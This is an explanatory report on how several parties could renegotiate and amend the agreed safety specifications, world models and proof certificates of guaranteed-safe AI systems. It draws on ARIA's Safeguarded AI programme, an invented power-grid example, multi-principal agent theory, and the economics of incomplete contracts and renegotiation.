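# Renegotiating and amending agreed AI safety specifications over time

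## What parties agree on in guaranteed-safe AI, and why it has to change

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying an AI system only with a checked proof that it meets a written safety specification. The proof holds relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and the specification usually limits the probability of some harm. The company that runs the system, the authority that licenses it, and the people it could hurt often all have a stake in that limit. They have to agree on the specification, and sooner or later one of them will want to change it. Unlike an ordinary contract, which can change as soon as everyone signs, an amended specification also needs a new proof and then a way to put the changed system into operation.

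Researchers have written a good deal about how to compose AI safety specifications and prove that a system obeys them, but far less about how several parties would change a specification already in force.

### World model, specification and verifier

The name "guaranteed-safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers that groups together approaches sharing three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It must also represent what people do not know. They can sometimes assign probabilities to the possibilities, but in other cases, including much human behaviour, they can only list them, and the proof must then hold for every possibility listed. The *safety specification* states, in the vocabulary of the world model, which effects are acceptable.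 The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its actions, satisfies the specification in that world model. The policy can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, as long as the verifier can establish the guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for humans to read and check. They put the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8, where testers can at least calculate how much they have not covered. Under their definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and ideally people should arrive at those criteria by collective deliberation. They do not specify in the definition who deliberates or whether they do so more than once.

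The evidence takes the form of a *certificate*, an idea from the theory of algorithms. A program returns its answer with enough supporting material for a second, much simpler program to check it. An advanced AI system may need to do a great deal of work to find the proof, but the checker can be a few hundred lines of code. This matters most when the parties distrust each other, because each can run its own checker without having to trust the developer or the AI that found the proof. They still have to trust the world model and the specification, so they will bargain over those.

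### One specification in words

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme around this approach. In the programme's founding document, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gave an example of what a formal specification might look like:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

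In rough terms, the formula compares two runs of the world model for each ω in the set Ω, where ω is one complete way in which everything uncertain could turn out. One run has the AI controller in the control slot S, and the other has a controller that does nothing. The probability that at least one person v comes to harm with the AI in charge but would have escaped harm otherwise must be less than 1 in 10,000.

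The parties could disagree about almost every symbol in that line. They must decide who belongs to V, what counts as harm, what probabilities to assign to the unknowns, where to set the ceiling, and whether "doing nothing" is a fair comparison. The formula depends on whether anybody comes to harm, not on how many people do, so an accident with one victim counts the same as an accident with a thousand. It also gives no credit for people the controller saves. Dalrymple offered it only as an illustration, and the parties to a real system could reasonably want something else.

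### The grid controller

In an invented example that this report will return to, a grid operator wants an AI system to balance supply and demand across a region's power network. A regulator has to license the system, and a group of hospitals also has a say because their patients could die in a long outage. The three agree that the yearly probability of a long hospital blackout must be at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier returns a certificate that the probability is at most 0.8 in 10,000, and the system goes live.

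They have good reason to use an absolute ceiling instead of Dalrymple's formula. A grid that nobody balances soon fails, so the hospitals would lose power in the do-nothing run too, and nearly any blackout the controller caused would pass the comparison.

In its account of the projects it funds, ARIA describes certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, composed with a world model, satisfies its specification. The figure of 0.8 in 10,000 therefore applies to one combination of policy, specification and world model, and changing any of the three reopens the question of safety. If the operator retrains the controller to waste less energy, the certificate does not cover the new policy. If the hospitals win a stricter ceiling of 0.5 in 10,000, the controller may well meet it, but nobody has shown that it does. If engineers correct the world model, the old proof is still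 mathematically valid, but it relies on an inaccurate model of the grid.

A change *tightens* a specification if it permits fewer behaviours than before, and *loosens* it if it permits more. Lowering the ceiling to 0.5 in 10,000 tightens the specification, and so does defining a long outage as one that lasts four hours instead of eight. Raising the ceiling to 2 in 10,000 loosens it, though the existing certificate already covers that change.

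A small calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much the guarantee depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the grid, with one step per day and a daily chance of 1 in 100,000 that the model fails, that gives 0.99999³⁶⁵ over a year, or about 0.9964. The shortfall is about 36 in 10,000, far more than the ceiling the parties negotiated. For model error to fit into the gap between the certificate and the ceiling (0.2 in 10,000), its daily probability would have to stay below about 1 in 18 million. This calculation is pessimistic, since it treats every error in the model as a blackout. Still, the parties could spend months negotiating over the difference between 0.5 and 1 in 10,000 while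 most of the risk comes from an assumption that none of them has questioned.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several defences. Operators can monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, as they point out, and the same is true of a power grid, so there should be a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Operators can also deploy the system for a limited term, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With these defences, the hospitals would learn that the agreement was out of date and the power would probably stay on in the meantime, but the three parties would still have to work out what to agree on next.

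### Three causes of change

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes scales for specifications and world models, and the cases at the top of these scales would remove much of the need for amendment. The top case for specifications encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts. The top case for world models is a specification that holds in every possible world, so no discovery about the actual world can invalidate it. Neither is available for a power grid, so the agreed terms will go out of date. This can happen because of new knowledge, new circumstances or values, or new parties.

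New knowledge can require a change to the specification even when the world has stayed the same. Safety engineers routinely multiply the failure rates of redundant components. If two components fail independently, each at most once in n, both fail together at most once in n². Suppose that two power lines feed the hospitals, each with a yearly failure probability of just under 0.9 per cent, and that a long blackout requires both to fail. Multiplying gives roughly the certified 0.8 in 10,000. Then a survey finds that both lines cross the same flood plain. The parties can no longer assume that the lines fail independently, and the true probability of a long blackout could be anything up to nearly 0.9 per cent, close to ninety times the ceiling.

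In other cases the world has changed. Dalrymple mentions new rooftop solar installations, which require engineers to keep updating their models of the network, and a lockdown that shifts the pattern of demand for power. The framework paper gives the example of a self-driving car that drives a million test miles without intervention. This is some evidence of a low failure rate, but it might no longer hold once human drivers get used to such cars, because they may start to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues think that deploying powerful AI will often create unprecedented situations in this way, and that designers should assume it will. Values can also change while the model remains accurate. After a blackout abroad has killed patients, the public may refuse a risk that it tolerated the year before.

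A specification may also fail to protect parties who join later. Suppose a chain of care homes connects to the network. Its residents had no part in negotiating the specification, which mentions only hospitals. The controller could cut off the care homes first in every shortage, and its certificate would remain valid. Monitoring would not reveal an anomaly either, because everything would still match the model.

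Distinguishing these causes matters because they call for different kinds of argument. Engineers can, at least in principle, settle a dispute about a flood plain by inspecting it, but no survey can establish how much risk hospital patients ought to bear or what the existing parties owe to a latecomer. In practice the causes will be hard to separate, sometimes because a party blurs them on purpose. A grid operator that wants looser terms has an incentive to present the change as a technical correction to the world model, since a revised probability attracts less attention than a revised ceiling. That correction would change the behaviour the specification permits without changing its text, so an amendment rule that covers the specification and leaves the world model to the engineers would miss it.

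### What ARIA planned, and what became of it

Dalrymple's plan of early 2024 provided for change. Its three technical areas were "scaffolding" (the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs), machine learning, and applications. The scaffolding was to include version control for specifications and world models, like that used for code. People would propose changes as patches, and human reviewers would audit every patch before it could be accepted. The machine-learning area included a "sociotechnical gate", responsible for developing and amending processes by which diverse stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, suggesting quantitative bargaining solutions, and making the go/no-go decision on each deployment. Dalrymple included it because he thought a recipe for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications would be dangerous if the people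 affected had too little say in those specifications.

The word "amend" in that remit applies to the processes of deliberation. The plan did not set out how the parties would reopen a specification already in force, or what majority or notice they would need. Version control lets people see who changed what and compare the old text with the new, but the parties still need a way to choose between competing changes.

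Dalrymple (2024) soon moved this work from machine learning to scaffolding in the revised *Safeguarded AI*, and renamed it "sociotechnical integration". He now saw it as part of what any successful application would need, and expected to fund several academic groups to do it openly. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million budget. It sought bargaining solutions that could handle irreconcilable differences in goals and risk tolerance. It also sought ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. The formula above ignores the number of people killed. Such a curve would correct this, because the parties could accept small accidents at one frequency and large ones only at a much lower one. None of the call's five example problems is about reopening a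 specification after deployment. ARIA later funded six teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, on which it had planned to spend £18 million. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and that he thought it more likely than not that he would end up choosing no team. The sociotechnical work continued because by then it was no longer part of that area.

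In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had taken over as programme director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It keeps the work on eliciting preferences and on bargaining, including cases where the parties' attitudes to risk are only partly known. The planned software would also make amendment easier. Its database would store certificates next to the world models they certify, and when two people's changes clashed it would identify the constraint they had violated. Adding new facts would not require rechecking everything already there. Ammann also raises a problem that directly affects agreements between organisations: a party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system actually running.

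The political ambition has shrunk since the first thesis, which set out the hope of a worldwide scientific consensus that frontier AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple argued that states and companies might then find it rational to cooperate, provided that the route to safety took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. They would verify certificates from each other's systems against internationally agreed norms. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on such a workflow "has become less likely", and she has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. For the foreseeable future, the parties to a guaranteed-safe specification are therefore more likely to resemble those in the grid example than the signatories of a treaty.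 Ammann's illustration is a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case.

### The missing evidence

No group of parties is known to have agreed on a specification of this kind, deployed an AI system under it and later amended it. ARIA's programme, which runs to the end of 2027, has not set out to produce direct evidence of how such amendments go. Anyone who wants to predict this has to reason from similar cases, each of which lacks some relevant feature.

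Formal models of bargaining can show what rational parties would do under stated assumptions, but not whether real hospitals and regulators fit those assumptions. Treaties on the environment and on nuclear weapons have many parties with opposed interests and a long record of revision. However, governments can decline to comply with a treaty, an option a hospital does not have with software that controls its power supply, and revising a treaty does not involve rerunning a proof. Engineers who work on verified software know a good deal about how much work it takes to repair a proof after a change, but usually one organisation owns the code and has nobody to bargain with. Blockchains combine voting with rules that machines enforce, and they help show who can really change such rules, though they mostly concern money and seldom involve a formal bound on physical harm. The safety policies of AI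 developers deal with the right hazards, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it without asking anyone.

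## Two parties sharing one AI agent: agreements they later want to reopen

Economists and computer scientists have studied a simpler case than the grid agreement, in which one AI agent acts for two parties and there is no safety proof. The parties choose the agent's policy together before it starts work. Even when both welcome the policy at the start, one of them, or the two together, can later want to reopen it. This can happen because they hold different beliefs about the world, or because one is more willing to wait for benefits than the other.

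### A bet with a cake as the stake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the effect of different beliefs with two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes but is not persuaded by it. Neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

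The robot could cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each, or it could give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Under the second policy, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. Once the cake arrives, one of them gets all of it and the other gets nothing.

The contingent policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would raise one party's expectation without lowering the other's. Yet the robot cannot carry it out by giving the two parties' interests fixed weights, the usual method since the economist John Harsanyi's work on combining people's preferences. Suppose each party has a weight of one half. Before the cake arrives, the robot favours the bet, which scores 27. When the cake turns out to be red, handing it to Alice scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and cutting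 it in half scores 20, so the robot cuts it. This is a failure of *dynamic consistency*, the property that a plan chosen in advance is still preferred when it is time to act. Other fixed weights also fail. For instance, if Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent chooses its action at every step i to maximise

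w₁ · P₁(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) · E₂[U₂]

The o's are the agent's observations so far and the a's are its past actions. P₁ is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to those observations, given those actions. E₁[U₁] is how well party 1 would expect to do from here under its own beliefs. The agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party's original beliefs gave to the observations.

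If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, against 20 for cutting it and 3 for giving it to Bob, so the robot honours the bet.

The proof treats the two parties as one imaginary decision-maker who will serve whichever party has the right picture of the world, but is unsure which party that is. The starting weights are this decision-maker's initial probabilities that each party is right, and each observation updates them by Bayes' rule. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that this decision-maker is a mathematical fiction. Predicting the colour of a cake does not make anyone more deserving of it. He argues for shifting the weights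 because the parties would otherwise forgo a deal that both prefer.

Suppose the grid operator expects a severe storm in 10% of winters and the hospitals expect one in 30%. They could agree on a controller that shifts its priorities between cheap power and extra reserves. After one stormy winter, the hospitals' weight would triple relative to the operator's. After five calm winters, the operator's weight would instead have grown by a factor of (0.9/0.7)⁵, or about 3.5, relative to the hospitals'. A verifier could check all of these branches in advance, so the priorities could change for years without anyone amending the agreement. Letting the same mechanism move the blackout ceiling would be unwise, though, because patients would lose protection whenever their hospitals had been too pessimistic about the weather.

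If the parties share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Harsanyi's fixed weights are right. Guaranteed-safe AI does not ensure shared beliefs, even though all parties accept a single world model, because a party can accept a model for the purposes of a proof while privately thinking that it exaggerates the danger of storms.

Critch also lists several things the theorem leaves out. A policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each will compare the result with what it could get without an agreement. They may have reason to misreport their beliefs. If Bob knows something Alice does not, she may want to buy that information before she bets against him.

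### Regret, and changes that suit everyone

Suppose the cake is red. Bob gets nothing and would like to reopen the deal, though his preferences have not changed. He would always have liked some cake in the red case, but he gave it up in return for the whole cake in the green case. If the two have only the cake to bargain with, any change that helps Bob takes something from Alice, so they could not both agree to an amendment.

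In a second situation, Bob can pay Alice, and both would gain from changing the deal. Half the cake is worth 20 to Bob, while Alice would lose only 10 by giving it up. If money is worth the same to both, he can pay her 15 for it. She ends up with 35 instead of 30, and he ends up with 5 instead of nothing. Bob still regrets the original bet, since an even split would have given him 20, but now Alice also wants to amend the deal.

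They would have done better to plan for payments from the start. If they had agreed to halve the cake whatever its colour and to bet 10 in money on the colour, each would have expected 20 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 28. The loser would still regret the bet, but they could not both gain from reopening the agreement.

An amendment rule has to treat these situations differently. When everybody gains, the parties only need a way to record their consent and, on the grid, a gain large enough to justify a new proof. When one party regrets the deal, somebody has to decide whether its wish counts. Critch and Russell do not settle this, but they suggest that making the implicit bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled".

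### Parties with different patience

Two parties who agree on every fact can still fail to keep to a plan if one is more patient than the other. Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of benefit received a year from now. Suppose two parties with equal weights and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 must choose between 10 units of benefit each at one date and 15 each a year later.

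| When the earlier date falls | Value of 10 each | Value of 15 each, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 13.5 + 4.5 = 18 |
| In five years | 5.90 + 0.02 = 5.9 | 7.97 + 0.01 = 8.0 |

When the choice is immediate, the pair take the 10. When it is five years away, they plan to wait for the 15, but once the five years have passed they face the choice in the first row and take the 10. Neither party has changed its preference. The patient party always prefers to wait, and the impatient party never does. Five years ahead, the impatient party hardly cares which they choose, so the patient party's preference decides the plan. When the date arrives, the impatient party cares a great deal, and its preference decides the choice.

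Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem is general. They assume that each person is perfectly consistent, with a constant discount factor and a well-behaved measure of satisfaction, and that everyone evaluates the same stream of benefits over more than two periods. The group must rank such streams, and if everyone prefers one stream to another, the group must prefer it too. If the members' discount factors all differ, the only time-consistent rankings are those that follow one member and ignore the rest. The 2015 journal version reaches the same conclusion. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies the same idea to companies, where a planner who averages over shareholders with different discount rates will be time-inconsistent.

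Voting does not solve the problem. Suppose the grid operator cares only about this year, the regulator values each year half as much as the one before, and the hospitals value all years equally. Each of the three plans below gives all three parties the same benefits, but the parties value those benefits differently. The numbers are adapted from an example by Jackson and Yariv.

| Plan | Benefit in years 1, 2 and 3 | Operator | Regulator | Hospitals |
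|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The operator and the hospitals would vote to replace A with B. The operator and the regulator would then replace B with C, and the regulator and the hospitals would replace C with A. Whichever one is in force, two of the three parties want to replace it and, under a simple-majority amendment rule, can do so. Each change could require a new certificate.

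### Whether a group can keep its plan

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is too demanding because it implicitly requires *time invariance*, under which the group must rank future streams in the same way at every date. A group that gives up time invariance can keep its plans without a dictator. To do so, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year. In the example with factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio between the weights triples each year, so after five years the patient party counts for 3⁵ = 243 times as much as the other. Waiting for the 15 then scores about 13.5 against 10, so the group keeps its plan.

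The arithmetic resembles Critch and Russell's, but there either party can win a bet about the weather, whereas under Millner and Heal's rule the impatient party loses influence every year, whatever happens. It can foresee this when it signs, and may well be content because it gets more of its way in the early years, the ones it cares about. But by year five it will have almost no say in a decision that matters to it.

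The evidence on how people behave is mixed. Jackson and Yariv had laboratory subjects choose between payments at different dates for groups whose members differed in patience. About three quarters of the subjects favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects could never revisit a plan once it was under way, so the experiment shows only that they judged near and distant choices differently. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected fixed weights and a common discount factor but found considerable support for weights that change over time as their rule requires.

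In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) derives a similar impossibility result and remedy for AI agents. The agent has to store one extra number for each party to record how far that party's weight has shifted. An agent that considers only the present state of the world cannot track these shifts.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two owners of a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million once and then earns $6 million a year. One owner, with a discount factor of two thirds, would expand at once. The other, with a factor of one third, would never expand. The plan with the highest combined value, about $14.1 million, is to wait exactly two years and then expand. The hotel looks the same in year two as at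 the start, so the agent has to count the years. If the owners instead recalculated from scratch every year with equal weights, they would always decide to wait another two years, so they would never expand and the combined value would be only $13.5 million.

Bahmani and colleagues show that an agent can always achieve the best combined value with a counter of this kind. After a limited number of steps, the best plan is to do what the most patient party wants and use the others' preferences only to break ties. The agent can compute the plan efficiently unless two discount factors are extremely close. Bahmani and colleagues do not consider whether the impatient parties would still tolerate the plan once their preferences only break ties.

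### Whether to enforce the original plan

One reason to enforce the plan is that Alice and Bob both expect to do better if it is binding. If they know that the loser can insist on an even split, they cannot really bet, and each expects 20 instead of 27. Both would therefore agree in advance to a rule that stops either from reopening the deal alone. Requiring unanimous consent would do this, but a party could then use its veto to demand payment for a change that everyone needs.

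Repeated revision can also lead to an outcome that hardly anyone would have chosen. In an example from Pitis, an agent serves two objectives, work and play, and puts little value on future play. Playing for one day and then working forever scores 3.20, working from the start scores 3.00, and playing forever scores only 1.00. The agent therefore decides to play today and work from tomorrow. But it faces the same calculation each day, so it ends up playing forever and scoring 1.00.

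Fairness can also favour the original plan. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers on high living, while Bertha has been careful. A planner who looks only at the future sees that their savings are unequal and takes money from Bertha to make them equal again. Millner and Heal suggest that most people would find this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already had the benefit of her share. Similarly, if a party to the grid agreement took cheap power in the early years in return for larger reserves later, and then asked to cancel the reserves, the others could object that it had already had the benefit of the cheap power.

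This all assumes that the people who made the plan also live under it. Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract, probably following its own views on how much the future matters. They predict this without claiming that it is right. Pitis makes the moral argument that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, as they would if every later period had to follow the preferences of the first, which is what a perfectly consistent agent does. His argument has some force for the grid, where the hospitals may be the same institutions in twenty years but will be treating different patients.

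The bet is also less fair than it looks. The cake policy treats Alice and Bob alike *before the fact*, in what each could expect when they agreed, but *after the fact* one has the whole cake and the other has none. People often accept unequal results from a fair lottery, but in a lottery everyone agrees on the odds. Alice and Bob's expectations add up to 54, although the cake is worth only 30 in total if one person gets all of it and 40 if they split it evenly. If the true chance of red is one half, each can really expect 15, less than the 20 from an even split. The policy looked good to both only because at least one of them was wrong. Pitis makes a similar objection to a related bargaining scheme, which is worse for the parties as a group when the agent is better informed than they are. He concludes that the parties should work to reconcile their beliefs. This seems the better course for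 a safety agreement, especially when a lost bet would harm patients who had no part in making it.

Pitis proposes two compromises between enforcing a plan permanently and reopening it at every step. In *N-step commitment*, the agent follows the plan for a fixed number of steps and then resets the parties' weights, much like an agreement with a renewal date. The drawback is that the impatient party regains its full influence at every renewal, so the agent in the work-and-play example would take a day off each time.

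The other compromise, *historical discounting*, has no fixed dates. At each step the agent blends the weights inherited from the plan with the weights that current preferences would give, using a number η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 it always follows the original plan, and at η = 0 it follows only current preferences. Pitis tries this in a version of the work-and-play example where preferences gradually shift towards playing once every ten days. With η = 1 the agent never adapts, and the plan is worth 3.200 by the standards of the first day. With η = 0.9 the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then settles into the new pattern, for a value of 3.105 by the same standards. With η = 0 the value is 2.635. In this toy case, the original decision-maker loses only about 3 per cent by letting later preferences eventually prevail, largely because heavy discounting makes the distant future matter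 little on the first day. The loss could be much higher for a party that cares almost as much about year twenty as about year one, as a hospital might.

The case for enforcement also covers only events that the parties foresaw. Critch and Russell's agent has a fixed list of possible observations, and each party assigns a probability to every one. Their paper leaves for future work the case where the parties stay active after the agent is running. Suppose the hospitals accepted smaller reserves in return for priority after a storm. If the winters turn out calm and the hospitals complain, the operator can fairly answer that they took that risk. But if a survey then finds that both power lines cross the same flood plain, which nobody had considered, the operator can't give that answer, because the hospitals never agreed to bear that risk in exchange for anything.

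## A joint project where one party invests first: hold-up and renegotiation

Economists call an agreement an *incomplete contract* if it has no clause for some event that matters. The grid agreement was incomplete because none of its three parties had thought about the flood plain. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, give another reason for gaps: the parties may be unable to describe an event precisely enough for a court to verify later that it happened. The parties therefore expect to revise their terms, and this expectation affects what they do long before any revision.

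### Who decides when the contract has no answer

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, imagine a publisher who orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run and the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this power a *residual right of control*, the right to make any decision about an asset that the contract hasn't assigned to someone else.

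It is less obvious who has this right on the grid, because the controller will do something in every situation, including those nobody considered, so a gap in the agreement doesn't force anyone to make a decision. Residual control depends on who can change the controller and who can refuse a change. If the operator owns the controller but needs the hospitals and the regulator to approve any new specification, all three share residual control.

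Some gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a review of this economics for AI researchers, point out that a party with private information may keep quiet about a missing clause because asking for it would reveal what the party knows. An operator that already suspected both power lines crossed a flood plain would have little reason to propose a clause on flooding, and might not even commission a survey. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent has less incentive to gather information when its superior has both the right and the knowledge to overrule it.

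### Why a worthwhile investment does not happen

Suppose the hospitals could spend $6 million on verification tools that model their backup generators in detail. The verifier could then certify the same blackout ceiling with smaller reserves, saving the operator $10 million. Together, the two parties would be $4 million better off.

The tools are useless without the operator's cooperation, and the hospitals can't get their $6 million back. Once the tools exist, the two sides have to agree on how to divide the $10 million. If they split it evenly, the hospitals receive $5 million after spending $6 million. They can foresee this, so they never build the tools. This is called *hold-up*, when one party uses another's sunk investment or need for consent to extract better terms. It can happen even if the operator isn't unusually greedy, because an even split of the $10 million looks fair but ignores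 the money already spent.

Hold-up can also lead the first party to invest less rather than not at all. If a basic version of the tools costs 2 and saves 5, the hospitals will build it, because their half of the saving is 2.5. The joint gain is then 3 instead of 4. An outsider might not notice the loss, because the two parties are still cooperating.

Grossman and Hart's formal model has the same structure. Two firms sign a contract that can only settle who owns what. Their managers then invest separately, and once everyone can see what has happened, they renegotiate at no cost and always make the best decision available at that stage. The loss occurs earlier, at the investment stage, because ownership determines what each side could do if talks failed, and therefore how much each can expect to gain from its investment. Better mediators at the amendment stage would not fix this, since the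 talks already succeed.

Changing who owns the controller might lead the hospitals to invest. If they owned it and could obtain 8 of the 10 without the operator, they would receive that 8 plus half of the remaining 2, or 9 in total, so they would spend the 6. But the operator would then have less reason to invest in its own improvements. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when doing so would raise its own management's productivity more than it would lower the other's. Productivity can't be the only criterion in a safety agreement, because the party with the most useful investment to make may not be the one that an accident would hurt.

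### A price fixed in advance

A simpler solution is to agree on a price before anyone spends money. If the operator must pay $8 million for the tools on delivery, each side gains $2 million. Any price between $6 million and $10 million leaves both better off. But the price has to be enforceable, or the operator can refuse to pay it once the tools exist, knowing that the hospitals would rather accept $5 million than get nothing.

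Guaranteed-safe AI could make this kind of contract easier to enforce. The operator could place the $8 million in an account controlled by software that releases the money when the checker accepts a certificate for the controller with smaller reserves. Neither side would have to trust the other or go to court.

However, paying for what a checker can verify can lead people to neglect what it can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. A teacher paid according to test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, hospitals paid for a certificate have a reason to choose a generator model that makes the proof easy, and less reason to find out whether the generators start in cold weather.

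The parties also have to know in advance what they want to buy, so they couldn't have set a price for a flood model before anyone had thought of flooding.

### Enforcement creates a second hold-up

Now suppose software enforces the agreement and will load a new specification only if all three parties approve it. Some years later, an amendment would be worth $20 million to the hospitals and the regulator together but would cost the operator $1 million. Everyone would gain if the others paid the operator $2 million.

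The operator can ask for much more. If it bargains for an even split of the net gain of 19, it receives 9.5 on top of compensation for its loss, or 10.5 in total. If it can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can demand almost the entire 20. The others suffer here because nobody can change the terms without the operator, whereas the hospitals in the first example suffered because the operator was free to reopen them.

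A large payment only moves money from one party to another. Failure to agree is worse, and it becomes more likely when several parties have a veto. If two of them each demand 12 for an amendment worth 20, the total of 24 exceeds its value, so the amendment fails and the old specification stays in force. When the amendment would correct a danger to patients, the operator can probably wait longer than the hospitals.

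Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to Oliver Hart's insight that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second. A party granted a veto at the start can therefore trade it for concessions later, so parties may ask for a veto even when they have little to protect.

### Penalties that everybody would rather cancel

Where no court or software can enforce an agreement, the parties have to deter violations by threatening to retaliate. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, examine which of these threats are credible if the parties can talk again after a violation. One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma, played over and over by two parties. In each round, a party receives one of these payoffs:

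| | The other party keeps the agreement | The other party breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the agreement | 2 | −1 |
| It breaks the agreement | 3 | 0 |

Each party could threaten to break the agreement forever if the other broke it once. If both believed the threat, they would keep the agreement. But after a violation, carrying out the threat would give both 0 in every later round, when they could have 2. The offender would suggest forgetting the matter, and the victim would have good reason to accept. Because both parties can foresee this, neither has much to fear from breaking the agreement.

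Farrell and Maskin call an arrangement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the parties never reach a point where both would prefer what it prescribes at some other point. Permanent retaliation fails this test because both would rather return to cooperation. An arrangement is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if, in addition, the parties never reach a point where both would prefer a different weakly renegotiation-proof arrangement.

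A penalty that benefits the victim can pass the weak test. Suppose that after a violation the offender must keep the agreement for one round while the victim breaks it, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 in the penalty round instead of 2, so it has no reason to cancel the penalty. The offender gained 1 by cheating but loses 3 in the penalty round, because it gets −1 instead of 2. The penalty therefore deters cheating if the parties value the next round at more than a third of the current one. Under the same condition, the offender prefers to accept the penalty, because if it refused, it would get 0 instead of −1 in that round but the penalty would restart in the next.

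This penalty is still wasteful, because it reduces the parties' combined payoff in that round from 4 to 2. If they can pay each other, both would rather replace it with a fine. For example, the offender could pay the victim 2 while both kept the agreement, leaving the offender with 0 and the victim with 4. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) prove that strongly renegotiation-proof arrangements exist when the parties are patient enough and have enough money to transfer.

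On the grid, suppose the operator has promised to share its monitoring data, and the penalty for withholding it is that the controller shuts down. A shutdown would endanger the hospitals' patients, so if the three parties can amend the agreement unanimously, they will cancel the penalty whenever it falls due, however reliable the software that enforces it. If they can't, the software will carry out a punishment that none of them wants. An obligation to pay for extra reserves would be a better penalty, since the hospitals would not want to waive it.

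Some bargains have no suitable penalty. Farrell and Maskin also consider two firms that compete on price and would like to share a monopoly's profits. They can sustain this only if each firm receives at least almost a third. To punish its rival, a firm must charge prices low enough to hurt the rival but high enough to profit from the punishment. A rival with a small share could earn at least as much by undercutting those prices. If something similar holds for safety agreements, very unequal ones will be hard to sustain by threats alone.

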